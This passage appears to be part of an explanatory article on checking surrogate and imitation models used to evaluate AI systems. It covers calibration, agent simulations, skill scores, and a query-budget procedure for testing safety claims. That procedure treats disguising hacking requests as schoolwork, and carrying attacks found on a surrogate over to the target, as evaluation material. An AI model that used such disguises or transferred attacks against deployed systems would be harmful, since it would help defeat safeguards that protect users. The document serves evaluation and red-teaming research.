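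Persson and colleagues tested their method on 417 experiments in which the website Upworthy had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article, one a question and the other not. The questions lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions, averaged over ten answers per headline, gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The best calibration raised the estimate to 0.079 points, or 68%. They write that calibration closed the gap, because the remaining difference was within sampling error, but the best estimate was still about a third below the real effect.

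The bound was too loose to rule anything out when the researchers calibrated on earlier experiments and checked the result on later ones. The two sets overlapped so little that the bound came to 3.30, but two estimated effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 2. The actual error was at most 0.00013.

Averaging several answers per prompt matters because random variation in a surrogate's answers makes effects look smaller. In the simplest model that Persson and colleagues consider, the share of the effect that calibration recovers is

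R = V / (V + σ²/K),

where V is the variance of the surrogate's average answers across prompts with the same known features, σ² is the random variance between repeated answers to one prompt, and K is the number of answers per prompt. If V and σ² are equal, single answers recover half the effect and averages of ten recover 91%.

### Testing surrogates that act

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so if a surrogate makes one choice differently from the target, it may face different situations from then on. Agreement on a fixed list of inputs can't show how the surrogate behaves after the two diverge.

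Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, dealt with this problem in a simple simulation. Up to 17 language-model agents moved around a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of where the others were and chose to advance, stay or move back. A full run took 1,700 calls to GPT-5.4 mini, so the researchers fitted small statistical models to predict its choices. They made one surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions: a short numerical summary and two kinds of histogram, which listed the share of agents in each part of the circle. They then evaluated the surrogates at four levels:

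1. Repeatability: does a surrogate fitted to one batch of GPT's answers predict a second batch of answers to the same inputs?
2. Unseen inputs: does it predict GPT's answers to inputs left out of its training data?
3. Inputs the system generates for itself: do the situations that arise in a running group resemble the training inputs, and did GPT respond consistently to similar inputs?
4. Prospective prediction: can the surrogate, with no further changes, predict new runs with GPT?

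All three surrogates met the researchers' criteria on unseen inputs, but both histogram surrogates failed at the third level. For one, none of the 36 test situations had adequate support in the training data. For the other, every situation had an exact match, but GPT's answers to similar inputs were often inconsistent, and only 5.3% of 1,430 situations had adequate support. The researchers stopped work on both before paying for new runs.

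Tests on unseen inputs had missed a fault in the surrogate for the numerical summary. In some situations that arose in groups, it gave a 4–24% chance of staying still where GPT always moved. The researchers corrected this, froze the surrogate and compared it with 44 new runs. On average, it predicted GPT's choices and the group's final alignment better than the uncorrected version, although not on every measure. This shows that the correction helped, but not that the surrogate is accurate enough to replace GPT.

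Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a misleading surrogate for GPT in this simulation. When each action moved an agent by the larger of two distances, groups of GPT agents lined up in all six runs that used the numerical summary and in none that used either histogram. Haiku groups did the opposite.

Putting the same numbers in a table, or adding irrelevant text, also changed GPT's choices more than repeating the original prompt did. An evaluator should therefore give the surrogate and the target identical text, and repeat the comparison with several wordings.

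### Comparison with a simple reference

A surrogate can also score well because most of the inputs are easy. Suppose a target refuses 50 of 1,000 prompts. A program that never refuses agrees with the target on 95% of the prompts. A surrogate that agrees on 96% is hardly better, and if all 40 disagreements are missed refusals, it reproduces only 10 of the target's 50 refusals.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, corrects for this by comparing the surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

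skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference).

D is the disagreement with the target on the same inputs, which Burger measures as the average squared difference between predicted probabilities. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that does no better than the reference scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. If D is instead the share of answers that differ, the surrogate with 96% agreement scores 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2.

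Average skill can still be high when a surrogate performs poorly on the inputs that matter. In one experiment, Burger fitted simple models to a small neural network's predictions around each of 50 points that the network found hard to classify. The surrogates' skill, measured against a reference that always predicted the network's average output, was 0.742 over all test inputs but only 0.258 near the chosen points. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so the low skill there had little effect on the overall score. An evaluator should therefore calculate skill separately for each kind of input that the safety claim covers.

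The skill score also depends on the reference. Ezaki and colleagues used GPT's average response for a given number of other agents, ignoring where those agents were. For an imitation model, the unmodified starting model is usually a better reference, because the comparison shows what the copying added. If the starting model matches the target on 97% of prompts, a copy that matches it on 96% has a skill of −0.33.

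### A procedure for checking a surrogate

Suppose an evaluator has an imitation model and permission to send 2,000 queries to the target. They first state a claim about the target precisely enough for a test to disprove it. For example, they might claim that the target gives usable hacking instructions in response to fewer than 10% of single English messages that present the request as schoolwork. To test this, they need a source of such messages and a fixed rule for judging the answers.

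The claim determines which grade of equivalence the surrogate needs. Here, the surrogate only needs to agree with the real model on a distribution of disguised requests. If the claim were about every possible message, or about what fine-tuning would bring out, queries couldn't establish the required equivalence, so the evaluator would have to narrow the claim or ask for a different kind of access.

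The evaluator then looks for inputs on which the surrogate and the target might disagree. Much of this search doesn't require querying the target. For example, the evaluator can train a second surrogate from a different starting model and run both on many requests. When one refuses and the other complies, one of them must differ from the target. The evaluator can also try new wordings and, for agents, the situations the surrogate reaches through its own actions.

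They might divide the target queries into three groups:

- 500 requests drawn at random from the source. Only these give a fair estimate of the overall disagreement rate, and they can reveal errors that both surrogates share. If there are no disagreements, the earlier 3/n bound puts the rate below 0.6%.
- 1,000 requests on which the evaluator suspects a disagreement, along with attacks that worked on the surrogate. If an attack also works on the target, that is a finding about the target, however poor the surrogate is. The evaluator can use these answers to calibrate or retrain the surrogate.
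- 500 new random requests for a final test, since answers that the evaluator has used to improve the surrogate can't also show how good it is.

Persson and colleagues decide how much real data to collect by weighing its cost against the consequences of a wrong decision. By that reasoning, an evaluator should ask for more queries to the target model when a mistake would be serious or when the safeguard is unlike those used for calibration.

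Before the final test, the evaluator freezes the surrogate, the prompts and the scoring rule, and registers predictions, as OpenAI's researchers did for deployment simulation. Ezaki and colleagues recorded their plans in their own files, so outsiders have to trust them that the plans came before the results. Registering the predictions with a third party would avoid this.

Suppose the surrogate gives harmful answers to 30 of the 500 final requests. If the target's true rate is the same, it should give harmful answers to roughly 20 to 40. The evaluator records this range and the list of 30 requests. The target then gives harmful answers to 31 requests, but only 5 of them are on the list. The surrogate predicted the rate accurately, but it is nearly useless for identifying which requests the target will answer harmfully, since two unrelated lists of this size would share about two requests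 by chance.

The target's 500 answers also support the claim directly, without the surrogate. The check adds some reason to trust the surrogate's rate on thousands more requests of the same kind.

### When nobody can query the target

Sometimes an evaluator can't query the target, as with the internal OpenAI prototype involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluator can still state the claim, decide which grade of equivalence it requires and compare surrogates with one another. But when two surrogates disagree, the evaluator can't tell which one matches the target.

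Without any of the target's answers, the evaluator also can't calibrate the surrogate, run the falsification test or calculate the surrogate's skill. They can register predictions but can't check them, and they can't confirm that the target shares a failure found on the surrogate. In the earlier example, the probability that the target has the flaw stays at 67% or 40%, and even those figures depend on a guess about how often the two models share flaws.

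A developer can run the evaluator's prompts on the target model and return the answers without giving the evaluator access, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer used the right model and left nothing out. The evaluator can also compare the surrogate with old transcripts of the target, but only on the inputs those transcripts contain. A third option is to calibrate the surrogate against an earlier model from the same developer and assume that the surrogate relates to the target in the same way.

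Persson and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can verify the effect of a new intervention without real outcomes, and that the assumptions are hardest to justify where surrogates could bring the greatest benefit. An evaluator who must rely on these assumptions should publish the assumed chance of a shared flaw next to the result, so readers can redo the calculation with their own figure.
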